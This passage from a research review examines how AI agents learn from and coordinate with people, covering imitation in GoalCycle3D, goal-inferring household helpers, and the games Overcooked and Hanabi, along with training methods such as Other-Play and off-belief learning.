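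To test recall separately, the researchers divided a long episode into ten periods of 900 steps and showed the demonstrator only in the first. They ran this test in the four-sphere worlds with the bot and again with the human recordings. The agent trained with expert dropout kept performing well for several periods after the demonstrator had gone, although its training episodes had lasted only two periods. The agent trained without dropout could not keep going through even its first period without the demonstrator. Expert dropout therefore also taught the agent to remember a person's demonstration, although the researchers had applied it only to a bot.

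This experiment comes close to measuring the transfer gap, because people and bots demonstrated in the same worlds. But Bhoopchand and colleagues used it to compare the two agents, and they don't quantify the difference between the two kinds of demonstrator. CT would not measure that difference cleanly, because it divides by the demonstrator's own score. If a slow person scores 16 in an episode, an agent could earn 8 points by following them for half of it and then 10 by going faster alone, which would give it a CT of 1.06. With a demonstrator that matched its pace, the same agent's CT would be no higher than 1.

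In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, an overview of DeepMind's work, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) described the agents as learning new behaviours from "a single human demonstration" without training on human data. The recordings support this, and it is an achievement because the agent coped with the player's slow starts and varying routes.

All the recordings came from a single player, however, and Bhoopchand and colleagues say that they can't make statistically significant claims about people. The player also played near-optimally and knew that they were recording a demonstration, so they may have been showing the order as well as following it. Someone new to the game might visit a wrong sphere, forget the order halfway round or wander off. The task also leaves little room for individuality, because a player who knows the order has few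 sensible options except to walk to the next sphere.

A live demonstrator might slow down for an agent that has fallen behind, or go back and repeat a step it missed. They could also get in its way, or change course because it is blocking a sphere. Replay excludes both the help and the interference, so the agent could do better or worse if the same person played live. The result is best read as a test of one person's style, with few errors for the agent to cope with and no convention to break.

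### Which way round, and how much noise

The remaining tests used scripted demonstrators. One checked whether the agent was getting its information from the demonstrator or merely performing better with another player present. It used a design that Dawson and Foss introduced in a 1965 study of budgerigars, in which some animals see a task solved one way and others see it solved another. In GoalCycle3D, the two solutions are the two directions round the cycle, which earn the same reward. The bot demonstrated one direction in one episode and the opposite direction in a matched episode. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle that the agent completed went in the direction it had seen.

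The agent always went in the same direction as the bot. An agent that ignored the bot would have done so only about half the time, so this is very strong evidence that the agent learned from what the bot did. It is weaker evidence that the agent inferred a goal. An agent that understood that the order is rewarded in both directions could go either way, though it would have no particular reason to turn round. An agent copying a path would always go the way it was shown, so the perfect record fits copying at least as well as understanding.

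*Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, suggests that the agent's bias towards attending to the expert may be related to recognising intent, which some psychologists consider part of true imitation. However, the attention loss only requires the network to represent where the bot is, which it can do without predicting where the bot will go next.

The researchers also found units in the agent's memory that registered whether a demonstrator was present, and another that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere. Neither kind of unit represents the order of the spheres.

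More recent simulations also suggest caution about treating successful recall as evidence that an agent has inferred the demonstrator's goal. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), simulated learners searched for rewards while watching an expert, and later without it. They used simple rules that made the expert's choices more likely or more highly valued, without trying to infer what the expert wanted. Even so, they came to value actions much as the expert did, and they coped with new arrangements of rewards and new starting positions after the expert had left.

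In another test, reported only in the preprint, the team added increasing amounts of random noise to the movement of the demonstrator bot. The worlds were flat and had five spheres, and the bot was removed after 900 steps. The agent had never encountered a noisy bot in training, but it could still work out and recall the correct path with up to 30% noise. It could follow the bot successfully with up to 50% noise, beyond which the bot's behaviour was no longer usable for solving the task.

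This tolerance fits the theory's prediction for random slips, since a noisy bot is still trying to reach the right sphere. People's movements are probably much less erratic than those of a bot with 30% noise, so ordinary clumsiness is unlikely to make this agent fail. The gap between 30% and 50% also shows how much easier following is than remembering. A follower only has to stay close to the demonstrator, while an agent that will soon be alone has to learn the order of the spheres from the same unsteady movements.

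### Following a demonstrator who is wrong

The agent did much worse when the bot moved smoothly but visited the spheres in the wrong order. It followed the bot through the wrong spheres and repeated the same path after the bot had gone. In another episode, described in the preprint, the bot began correctly but switched to a wrong path halfway through, and the agent kept following.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a test of the same agent with a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following the bot and did far worse than a player moving at random. In the example order of red, blue, green, yellow and white, such a bot could go from red to green, white, blue, yellow and back to red, so that every move after the first sphere is wrong. An agent that followed it into 20 spheres would gain one point and lose 19, for a total of −18, while one that stood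 still would score 0.

Bhoopchand and colleagues call this objective misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong objective. The points in training rewarded visiting the spheres in the correct order, but an agent that had learned only to follow the bot would have earned just as many. The two objectives lead to different behaviour only when the demonstrator is wrong, and Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's training with near-perfect experts.

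The agent had the information to notice the problem, because it could see itself losing points at almost every sphere. But the bot it trained with never made mistakes, so a lost point during training probably meant that the agent had strayed from the bot's path and needed to follow more closely. The agents trained on simple worlds learned to test orders against their own points, so a network of this kind can use that information. Automatic domain randomisation may have made the failure more likely by keeping the main agent at a difficulty level where copying the bot worked better than checking for itself.

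The researchers tested wrong orders only with bots, but a person who misremembers the order would move as confidently as one who knows it, and nothing in the agent's training would lead it to treat the two differently. The agent tolerated a great deal of random noise but had no defence against a wrong order, much as the theory predicts for slips and habits.

### Training with experts who make mistakes

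Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed training the agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives. They expected such an agent to learn when to copy, whom to copy and when to explore for itself. They explicitly present this as a hypothesis in the preprint and did not test it.

Cook, Lu and colleagues later tested part of the idea in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024). They trained agents by reinforcement learning on simpler tasks, such as guessing a hidden sequence of digits, alongside an artificial expert that had access to the answer. The expert was always visible at the start of an episode and gradually disappeared over repeated attempts. They made the expert imperfect by corrupting its information about the answer, so it acted purposefully but pursued wrong targets. Such errors resemble a person's mistaken beliefs more than the shaky movements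 in the GoalCycle3D noise tests do.

After training, each new agent watched the best agent of the previous generation, and Cook and colleagues measured how much performance improved from one generation to the next. On the digit task, agents did worse if they had trained with experts that were too accurate, which Cook and colleagues attribute to copying too much. Training with experts that were too random also hurt performance, because the agents never learned to use a demonstrator. In a grid world where agents had to visit goals in a hidden sequence, the best experts to train with were more accurate than in the digit task, but still imperfect. Even there, performance usually dropped slightly in the last attempt or two, when the demonstrator was mostly or entirely absent, so the agents still depended on it somewhat too much.

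These results support the proposal in one important respect, since they show that a near-perfect training partner can make an agent worse at learning from others. They also suggest that the right amount of error depends on the task, which makes it hard to choose in advance. But the main experiments measured improvement over generations, and an agent can improve on a slightly flawed demonstrator without being able to reject one that is wrong at every step. The demonstrators were also all artificial, and the researchers designed their errors, so the experiments don't show whether the same training would help an agent notice that a real person has the order wrong.

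## Live trials in which the agent must infer the person's goal

In a live trial, a person who sees the agent pursue the wrong goal can correct it or work around it. Some studies of helpers don't include live trials. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) meta-trained a helper that watched an agent walk towards one of four targets and then decided whether to open a shortcut for it through a wall, but they tested the helper only with artificial agents. The lemon-and-plum helper did play with people, in 2019, and its designers counted the games in which it chose the wrong fruit.

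### The fruit game with a person

In the version that people played, Woodward and colleagues gave the helper only a 64-by-64-pixel colour image at each step. The image was centred on the helper, so it showed the whole grid only when the helper stood in the middle. The learned partner received a similar image centred on itself.

At each step of training, the two networks jointly estimated how many points the pair would still earn after a given pair of moves. One step later, a better estimate came from adding the points the pair had just scored to the networks' slightly discounted estimate for the best moves from there. The training loss was the squared difference between the two estimates, summed over the episode.

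The joint estimate was the sum of a score for the situation, based on both players' memories, and a score for each player's move, based only on what that player had seen. Once trained, the helper needs only the scores for its own moves and picks the move that scores highest. It uses nothing from inside the partner's network, so a person can replace the partner without any change to the helper. However, 64% of training runs that learned from images failed even with this loss, so the ten helpers that people met presumably came from the minority that worked.

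A perfect helper can add only about a point in this game. Woodward and colleagues measured this in an easier version, with shapes instead of fruit and an exact description of every cell instead of an image. The trained partner scored 4.0 points alone, 4.6 with a trained helper and 4.9 with a helper that could see which shape was right. A helper without memory collected nothing, while the trained helper provided about two-thirds of the possible gain.

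In the user study, ten people unfamiliar with the research each played 20 games alone and 20 with one of the ten helpers, with the two settings in random order. They had ten practice games in each setting. They were told that the helper did not know the right fruit and had to learn it from them.

| Players | Joint score | Points from the partner or person | Points from the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
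| Trained partner alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| Trained partner with helper | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | – |
| Person with helper | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Person with helper, leaving out games where it chose the wrong fruit | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

People scored significantly higher with the helper than without it (t-test on each participant's change in score, confidence above 99%). But they gained only 0.4 points, while the trained partner gained 0.7. Slow or clumsy play can't explain much of this difference, because people playing alone did almost as well as the trained partner.

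Most of the difference came from the helper misreading the goal. In 12% of the games (about 24 of 200), the helper collected only the wrong fruit. When Woodward and colleagues left these games out, people and helpers scored as well as the trained pairs. They concluded that the helpers could coordinate with people as well as with their training partners, but sometimes failed to infer what people wanted.

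Judging from the averages in the table, when the helper inferred the wrong goal it lost about three points per game, and the pair finished with about half a point, far less than the 3.8 that a person earned alone. Rounding makes these figures rough, but they suggest how accurate a helper has to be. If a helper added 0.9 points to what a person earns alone when it was right and subtracted 3.3 when it was wrong, it would stop being useful at an error rate of about 21%. The helpers in these trials had an error rate of 12%.

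The 12% may also understate the problem, because it excludes games in which the helper started on the wrong fruit and then switched, and because it comes from people who had practised and knew that the helper was learning from them. The comparison with the trained pairs also slightly favours the helpers, because Woodward and colleagues removed misread games from the human results but not from those of the trained pairs, which may also have had some.

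They attribute the errors to co-adaptation: each helper had adjusted to the habits of the one partner it trained with. The best evidence comes from a separate experiment in which each player could see only the neighbouring cells. Both members of a trained pair tended to move in the same direction on the first step, but that direction varied between training runs. A person would have no way of knowing which convention a given helper had learned.

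Co-adaptation is a plausible explanation in the fruit game, but nobody tested it. The study has no scores for helpers paired with a partner from a different training run, so it doesn't measure the transfer gap. A helper might have misjudged an unfamiliar network's goal as often as it misjudged a person's.

### When standing still carries a message

In another of the 2019 experiments, Woodward and colleagues deducted 0.4 points from the pair's score each time the partner moved. The experiment shows that this training rule, though a natural way to teach a helper to save people effort, can produce one that people would find hard to use. With this penalty, the partner alone scored only 1.2 points. With a trained helper, the pair scored 3.6 points, of which the helper earned 3.2.

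The penalty for moving made staying still useful as a signal, and these pairs settled on much the same code as the pair in *Training an Interactive Helper*. If both players start next to a circle, a partner that wants circles steps onto it, gaining one point and losing 0.4 for the move. A partner that wants squares can signal that without a penalty by staying where it is.

In a hypothetical case, a person who doesn't know the code hesitates on the first step in one game out of five, and the nearest shape is the right one in half of all games. Hesitating when the nearest shape is right sends the helper after the wrong one, which happens in one game out of ten. The code does less harm when the person wants the other shape, because they will probably walk towards it instead of standing still. Walking loses 0.4 points a step but shows the helper the right direction.

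In a further experiment, the agents developed an even more elaborate code. The partner couldn't see the only object at first, and in half of the games the helper didn't know whether to collect it. In those games, the helper learned to ask by stepping into the partner's field of view. The partner then moved until it could see the object, took one more step towards it if it was good, and stopped if it was bad. Timing also mattered, because the partner ignored a helper that appeared later in the episode. A person would have to work out all of these conventions before they could use a missing step to tell the helper that the object was bad.

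The helpers in the user study had trained without a movement penalty, so the study doesn't show how people cope with a helper that draws conclusions from a person standing still. Participants may also have been unable to pause by accident. They had ten moves per game and a separate key for staying put, which suggests that the game waited for each choice and didn't count thinking time as standing still. In a real-time game, or with a robot in a kitchen, the helper would see every pause.

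### Watching a planner, then helping a person

Household tasks have far more possible goals than the fruit game, which has only two. In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) set up a challenge in which a helper watches one demonstration of a household task in a simulated apartment, then helps the demonstrator with the same task in a different apartment. A goal is a list of two to eight requirements, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. The helper sees the goals during training but has to infer them during testing.

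A scripted partner plays the demonstrator. It keeps track of where each object might be, starting with every location equally likely, and makes a new plan after every step. Its plans are reasonable but not perfect. The helper's inference network learned through supervised learning on more than 5,000 of these demonstrations, each labelled with its goal.

For new goals from a single activity, such as washing dishes, the network found 96% of the real requirements, and 85% of those it inferred were correct. When goals combined two activities, these figures fell to 64% and 68%, although the demonstrator was still the planner. Using these less accurate inferences, the best helper made the combined tasks faster, with a speedup of 0.21, but the share finished within the time limit fell from 95.4% without help to 88.6% with it.

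The preprint, *Watch-And-Help* (2020), describes two experiments with people. In the first, six people did 30 of the tasks alone and were slightly faster than the planner, but not significantly (p = 0.11). In the second, twelve other people did the same tasks in 90 trials with one of three helpers: one that planned all its actions, one that combined planning with reinforcement learning, and one that planned towards a randomly chosen goal.

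The three helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the planner. The scores of the two that used the inferred goal did not differ significantly between people and the planner (p = 0.1 and p = 0.62). The helper with the random goal scored significantly better with people (p = 0.03), because people noticed that it was pursuing a different goal and worked around it.

In one example, this helper moved a wine glass to the dishwasher when it belonged on the dinner table. The planner kept moving it back and the helper kept taking it away, so they never finished. A person in the same situation put everything else on the table first and moved the glass last. This worked because the task ended as soon as everything was in place. In a real home, the helper might still take the glass away afterwards.

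The people in these trials apparently never demonstrated anything, so the favorable results don't show that the helper can infer goals from human demonstrations. People took over the planner's role only in the second apartment, after the helper had inferred the goal from the planner's demonstration. The trials therefore test how well people can work with a helper that has inferred a planner's goal, correctly or incorrectly. This is easy to miss, and a recent review, *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), calls the challenge an important benchmark and describes the helper as inferring the goals of "human partners" from demonstration videos. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) correctly attributes the demonstration to the built-in agent.

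The study includes some evidence about how people's demonstrations would differ from the planner's. Eight raters watched replays of the planner and of people and rated how human each looked on a five-point scale. The planner averaged 3.38 and people 3.72, a difference that was not significant. But some raters commented that people didn't look for objects in unlikely places and went back and forth between rooms less often. A person who opens the fridge is probably after food, while a planner that assigns every location equal probability might be looking for a fork. People's searches could therefore reveal more about their goals than the planner's do, but a network trained on the planner would not have learned to use that extra information.

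### Inferring the goal while helping

The 2023 successor, *NOPA*, removed the separate demonstration, so its human trials do test inference from people.

Like its predecessor, NOPA learned from a planner, not people. Puig and colleagues trained a network on 6,000 episodes in which the planner did household tasks alone. The network compares the apartment's current state with its initial state and proposes 20 possible goals. The planner then predicts what someone with each goal would do over the next 15 steps. If the person does something outside the prediction for a goal, NOPA discards that goal. When all 20 are gone or the 15 steps have passed, the network proposes another 20.

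This design should make NOPA fairly robust to human detours. If someone opens the wrong cupboard, few of the predictions will include that action, so NOPA may discard most of its proposals, including the correct one. But the new proposals depend only on how the apartment has changed, and looking in a cupboard changes very little. A Bayesian agent with the wrong model of people can assign more probability to the wrong goal with every odd step, whereas NOPA is more likely to return to its earlier uncertainty. It would still have trouble with a person who moves things unrelated to the task, because moving them changes the apartment.

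NOPA also reduces the harm from wrong guesses. If a person has picked up two forks, NOPA may infer with confidence that they need two plates but not which table they are setting. It then hands them the plates instead of choosing a table. If NOPA has picked up an object that turns out not to be needed, it puts the object back. The fruit-game helper had no such options because it lost a point whenever it touched the wrong fruit.

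Ten people new to the system took part in 40 trials based on ten tasks. In each trial they worked alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, a simpler helper that always pursued the goal the network rated most likely, or one that pursued a random goal. They didn't know which helper they had. The helpers again ranked in the same order as with the planner, and NOPA's speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the planner (p = 0.40).

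That is encouraging, but ten tasks are too few to rule out a substantial loss. With ten pairs of results, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is about as large as the standard deviation of the differences across tasks. The speedups are probably noisy too. The forty trials include only one for each task and condition, so if one person was unusually slow when working alone, every helper on that task would look better than it was.

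People may also have compensated for NOPA's mistakes, as participants did with the random helper in the earlier study, but the speedup can't show whether they did. Scoring the inferred goal in the human trials, as Puig and colleagues did with the planner, would have shown how often NOPA misread people and how quickly it recovered.

### People who infer the robot's plan

In *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023), a simulated robot and a human figure tidy a house by moving two objects to their proper places. The robot is told from the start where both objects are and where they belong, so the goal is not hidden, and it has to work out only which object its partner is going for. It sees the partner's position but has no direct access to their actions or intentions.

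Two versions of the robot worked with people. One had trained with a single learned partner, and the other with three scripted partners. Two of the scripted partners each always moved one particular object, and the third moved both. Before the human trials, the researchers tested the robots with ten artificial partners, about a third of which were familiar to each robot from training. The robot trained with a single partner finished 51% of the tasks with these ten, compared with 98.5% with its own partner. The robot trained with three scripted partners finished about 72% with the ten.

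Thirty people then controlled the human figure with a mouse and keyboard, doing ten episodes alone and ten with each robot. All of these episodes succeeded.

| Condition | Average steps to finish | Share of objects the robot moved | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,253 | – | – |
| Robot trained with one learned partner | 937 | 36% | 12% |
| Robot trained with three scripted partners | 1,015 | 44% | 13% |

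Both robots succeeded more often with people than with mostly unfamiliar artificial partners, so the transfer gap here is nominally negative. The researchers explain that people reacted to the robot much more than the artificial partners did. People inferred which object the robot was going for and changed their own plans, or stepped aside to let it pass. They could also finish the whole task themselves if the robot did nothing useful, which an artificial partner that only ever moved one object could not do.

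Both robots saved people a significant number of steps, but the difference between the two was not significant. This weakens the study's conclusion that tests with artificial partners can predict how robots will rank with people. The predicted ranking held clearly for the share of objects moved, but the difference in speed may be due to chance. The researchers also conclude that their artificial partners do not accurately capture how people interact with a robot.

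### Whether the trials measured the inferred goal

Of these four studies, only the fruit game provides an error rate for goals inferred from people.

| Study | Was the goal hidden? | Whose behaviour revealed it? | People working with a helper | Measure of the inferred goal in the human trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward and colleagues (2019) | Yes, one of two fruits | The person's | 10 | Share of games with only the wrong fruit (12%) |
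| *Watch-And-Help* (2021) | Yes, a list of requirements | Apparently the planner's | 12 | Participants' ratings |
| *NOPA* (2023) | Yes, one of 661 goals | The person's | 10 | None, only speedup |
| *Habitat 3.0* (2023) | No | – | 30 | None |

The ratings in *Watch-And-Help* come closest to measuring goal inference in a household. After each trial, participants rated how much the helper knew about the true goal, from 1 (no knowledge) to 7 (perfect knowledge). The ratings agreed with the objective scores, but participants could judge only by what the helper did. They might have underrated a helper that knew the goal but kept blocking the doorway, or overrated one that guessed wrong but happened to open the right cupboard.

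The size of the goal list makes it hard to apply the 12% figure to other tasks. With hundreds of possible household goals, a helper will rarely get every item right but will often get some right, because many goals include the same items, such as plates or forks. A household trial would therefore need to measure partial success, for example as the share of items the helper has right when it first acts.

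All four helpers date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are those of older systems. More recent trials have also hidden the person's goal from the agent. They include the 2026 robot pilot that tracked the probability of each participant's true goal, and a trial of an assistant that helps people build in Minecraft without being told what they are building.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) paired 40 people with an AI system, with the person as either the helper or the worker. The helper could see the worker's area in only half of the pairs. In those pairs, the helper could use the worker's actions as evidence of whether the two had understood each other. The same comparison would be useful for testing a household helper. If hiding the person's actions made no difference to the helper's performance, it could not have been inferring their goal from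 those actions, however much time it saved them.

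## Live play in cooperative games

Live trials of games with a known goal can still show what happens when an agent and a person follow different conventions, which is the suspected cause of the wrong guesses in the fruit game. Researchers have also compared how agents play the card game Hanabi with people and with partners from other training runs, a comparison the fruit-game study did not include.

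### How self-play creates conventions

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use a game with ten levers to show how conventions arise. Two players each choose a lever without talking. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they choose the same one.

In one game, two players score only if they choose the same lever out of ten. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth less. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, and the two players soon settle on one of the nine because it earns them more. Separately trained pairs are equally likely to settle on any of the nine, so players from two different pairs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average.

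Two strangers would earn 0.9 every time by pulling the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. Agents trained by self-play will never learn to choose it, because a pair that can already coordinate earns less from it than from any other lever.

Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called Other-Play, which prevents players from agreeing on arbitrary choices. It requires a list of the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling it that make no difference to play. In the lever game, these are the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. Self-play looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected joint score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

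the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ.

A player who favours the third lever now trains with a partner whose "third lever" could be any of the nine, so choosing it earns only 0.11 points on average, even in training. The shuffle never moves the tenth lever, which still earns 0.9. The Other-Play agents all chose the tenth lever, both in training and with partners they had not trained with.

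Real people might do something else, because they have cues that the method doesn't use. For example, if the levers stood in a row, two people might both choose the leftmost one.

### Overcooked in 2019

Self-play had produced agents that could beat experts at games such as Go without human data. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that this worked because those games are competitive. If an agent prepares for a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. Preparing for a perfect partner in a cooperative game is risky. In one of their examples, an agent makes a move that leads to 8 points if its partner replies correctly, but the partner replies wrongly and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

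The researchers tested the argument with a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, then plate it and serve it for 20 points. They designed five kitchens and trained separate agents for each.

One agent trained by self-play. Another came from a population of three networks that trained with one another, while a program repeatedly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the strongest. A third trained with a clone, a model that had learned to imitate people from recordings of their games with each other (behaviour cloning). In four of the kitchens, this third agent began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work.

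Carroll and colleagues first tested the agents with a human proxy, a second clone based on held-out recordings. The self-play and population agents had excelled with their own training partners, but with the proxy they struggled to do even as well as a clone did in their place. The agent trained with a clone did much better.

The proxy's mistakes limit what any partner can achieve with it. To estimate this limit, the researchers trained another agent with the proxy itself. This agent scored lower than the self-play agents did with copies of themselves, so part of the self-play agents' drop in score with the proxy was unavoidable. But they scored well below the estimated limit, so human error alone doesn't explain their poor results.

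The researchers also tested planners in two of the kitchens. A planner that modeled its partner as ideal did badly with the proxy, largely because the proxy moved much more slowly than the model predicted. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did well. When the planner used the other clone as its model, the pair often got stuck in a loop and scored little or nothing from then on, because each partner always made the same move in a given situation.

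In the live trial, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Across the kitchens, people scored significantly higher with the clone-trained agent than with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the population agent (p < 0.01). The advantage was smaller than it had been with the proxy and varied between kitchens.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Clone-trained agent with people | Problems with the self-play or population agents |
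|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Cooks easily collide | Beat both other agents, and pairs of people | Insisted on one route to the serving counter, even with someone in the way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | Did the same from one starting position, but from the other had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner | Self-play agent used only one of the two pots |
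| Coordination Ring | Cooks have to get past each other on a circular path | Beat both other agents, and pairs of people | Expected everyone to go round in one direction |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve soup alone | Roughly level with the better of the other two | – |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round | Roughly level with the better of the other two | – |

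In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent would wait for the person to deliver soup from its preferred pot while the person was filling the other one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It would not leave the shortest path when carrying a plate to collect soup, but when carrying onions it usually went whichever way the person was going.

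People also learned to work around the agents. In Cramped Room, they noticed the agent's fixed route and kept out of its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the differences were smaller with people than with the proxy, which can't learn. They attribute the weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the clone, which modeled people poorly in those kitchens.

The researchers excluded 41 games that were incomplete or in which people weren't really trying to cook, often because they were testing the agent by getting in its way. With those games included, the overall advantage over self-play narrowly misses significance (p = 0.06).

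The reason training with the clone helped is also uncertain. The clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent might have benefited from seeing more varied situations rather than more human ones. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the population agent should also have seen more variety but still did badly. But this population was only three similar networks that had learned together and could easily have shared a convention. Later trials, such as the one with 73 people in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), use more varied partners.

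These agents only had to anticipate the other cook's next job, such as filling a particular pot. Unlike the fruit-game helper, they had no memory and chose each move from the current state of the kitchen. They could respond to a person holding a plate but couldn't learn during a game that this person always went clockwise.

### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Hanabi requires more inference. Two players try to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or number in the other's hand. Hints are limited, and three wrongly played cards end the game. Each card played correctly earns a point, up to 25.

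If your partner tells you that one of your cards is green, the hint literally gives you only the colour. But your partner could have given many other hints, so you might conclude that they want you to play the green card now. Unlike the fruit-game helper, you already know your partner's goal, which is the same 25 points you want, but you have to infer facts about your own cards and the move your partner has in mind.

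Agents that learn Hanabi through self-play develop codes that partners they haven't trained with can't follow. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while a separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second. According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), pairs of separately trained learning agents scored only slightly above zero.

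To apply Other-Play to Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colours separately for each player during training, so an agent could no longer use red for one message and blue for another. This raised the average score from 2.5 to 15.3 when separately trained agents played together. When agents were also trained to predict whether their cards were playable, Other-Play raised the average from 17.7 to 22.1. All four kinds of agent scored about 24 with copies of themselves.

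Shuffling colours doesn't prevent every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

In a small live test, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Three wrong plays ended 45% of the games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of those with the self-play agent. The researchers also compared the two agents on each deck, using games played by different people. The Other-Play agent won 15 of the 20 comparisons, tied two and lost three (p = 0.004).

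These results also give a rough estimate of the transfer gap. The self-play agent had scored 21.0 with separately trained agents of the same kind, and it scored almost 12 points lower with people. The Other-Play agent's score with people was about six points below the 22.1 average for its kind. However, the unseen artificial partners were similar to the agents being tested. With a more varied set, the agents would probably have scored lower before they played with people, and the gap would have been smaller.

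Some of the loss also comes from how well people play. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 points for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site, and 15 for people paired with the best rule-based agents of the time. Compared with those averages, 15.75 was a good result for a learned agent, though it comes from only 20 games.

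### Equal scores, unequal preferences

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked whether people would also like playing with Other-Play. They compared it with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that follows common human conventions. Each of 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other, without being told which was which.

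Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it more reliable and felt that they and the bot understood each other better. Mental workload was the only direct comparison that didn't favour SmartBot, and some people reported a low workload with Other-Play because they had given up trying to work with it.

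Three people scored 24 in a game with Other-Play, the best result anyone achieved with it, and all three strongly preferred SmartBot.

| Participant | Total over three games with Other-Play | Total over three games with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 6 | 57 | 28 |
| Participant 19 | 68 | 48 |
| Participant 20 | 70 | 35 |

The ratings seem to have depended on how the agents responded to hints. One participant gave Other-Play several hints that it failed to act on, and complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Other-Play assumes that its partner also trained to play with strangers, whereas people often agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards. An agent that ignores these conventions can still score well if it plays the rest of the game skilfully, but each ignored hint suggests to the person that the agent doesn't understand them.

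Experienced players disliked Other-Play most, while novices rated the two agents about equally. This fits the explanation, because experts have more conventions for an agent to break. Siu and colleagues add that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, which is harder with an unpredictable partner.

The equal scores are less certain than the preference. The study didn't control which decks people got, and some decks are much harder than others. With only 29 people, it could also have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

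### Off-belief learning

An agent would be easier for strangers to play with if it didn't depend on private codes. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a training method that removes these codes and then reintroduces some reasoning about the partner in controlled steps. At level 1, the agent interprets every past move as if someone had made it at random, but plans as if both players will play well from now on. From a hint that a card is green, it therefore learns only that the card is green. At level 2, the agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 player had made them, so it can infer that the hint was probably meant to be useful. Each further level builds on the one below.

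A simple guessing game shows how level 1 agents differ from self-play agents. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play pairs agree on what the lamp means and earn 10 points. When researchers mix players from different pairs, half of the new pairs earn 10 points and the other half lose 10 because the two players read the lamp in opposite ways. Level 1 agents always remove the barrier and earn 5 points, even with a stranger.

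For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues also tested each kind of agent with a clone of human players.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a separately trained agent of the same kind | With a clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

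Level 1 scores lowest of the agents when each plays with a copy of itself, because it gives up the benefits of a private code, but it beats Other-Play by five points with the clone. Other-Play's 8.6 with the clone is not comparable with its 15.75 at the board game club, because a game ended by three wrong plays scored zero with the clone, while the club players kept the points they had.

This test still used a human proxy, and the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) does too. It provides better Hanabi proxies and uses them to test off-belief agents, an agent trained with a clone, and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1.

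*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested off-belief agents with people in a much larger live study. Each of the 241 participants played four games with one of eight kinds of agent and four with another. The off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, which showed that people could prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one.

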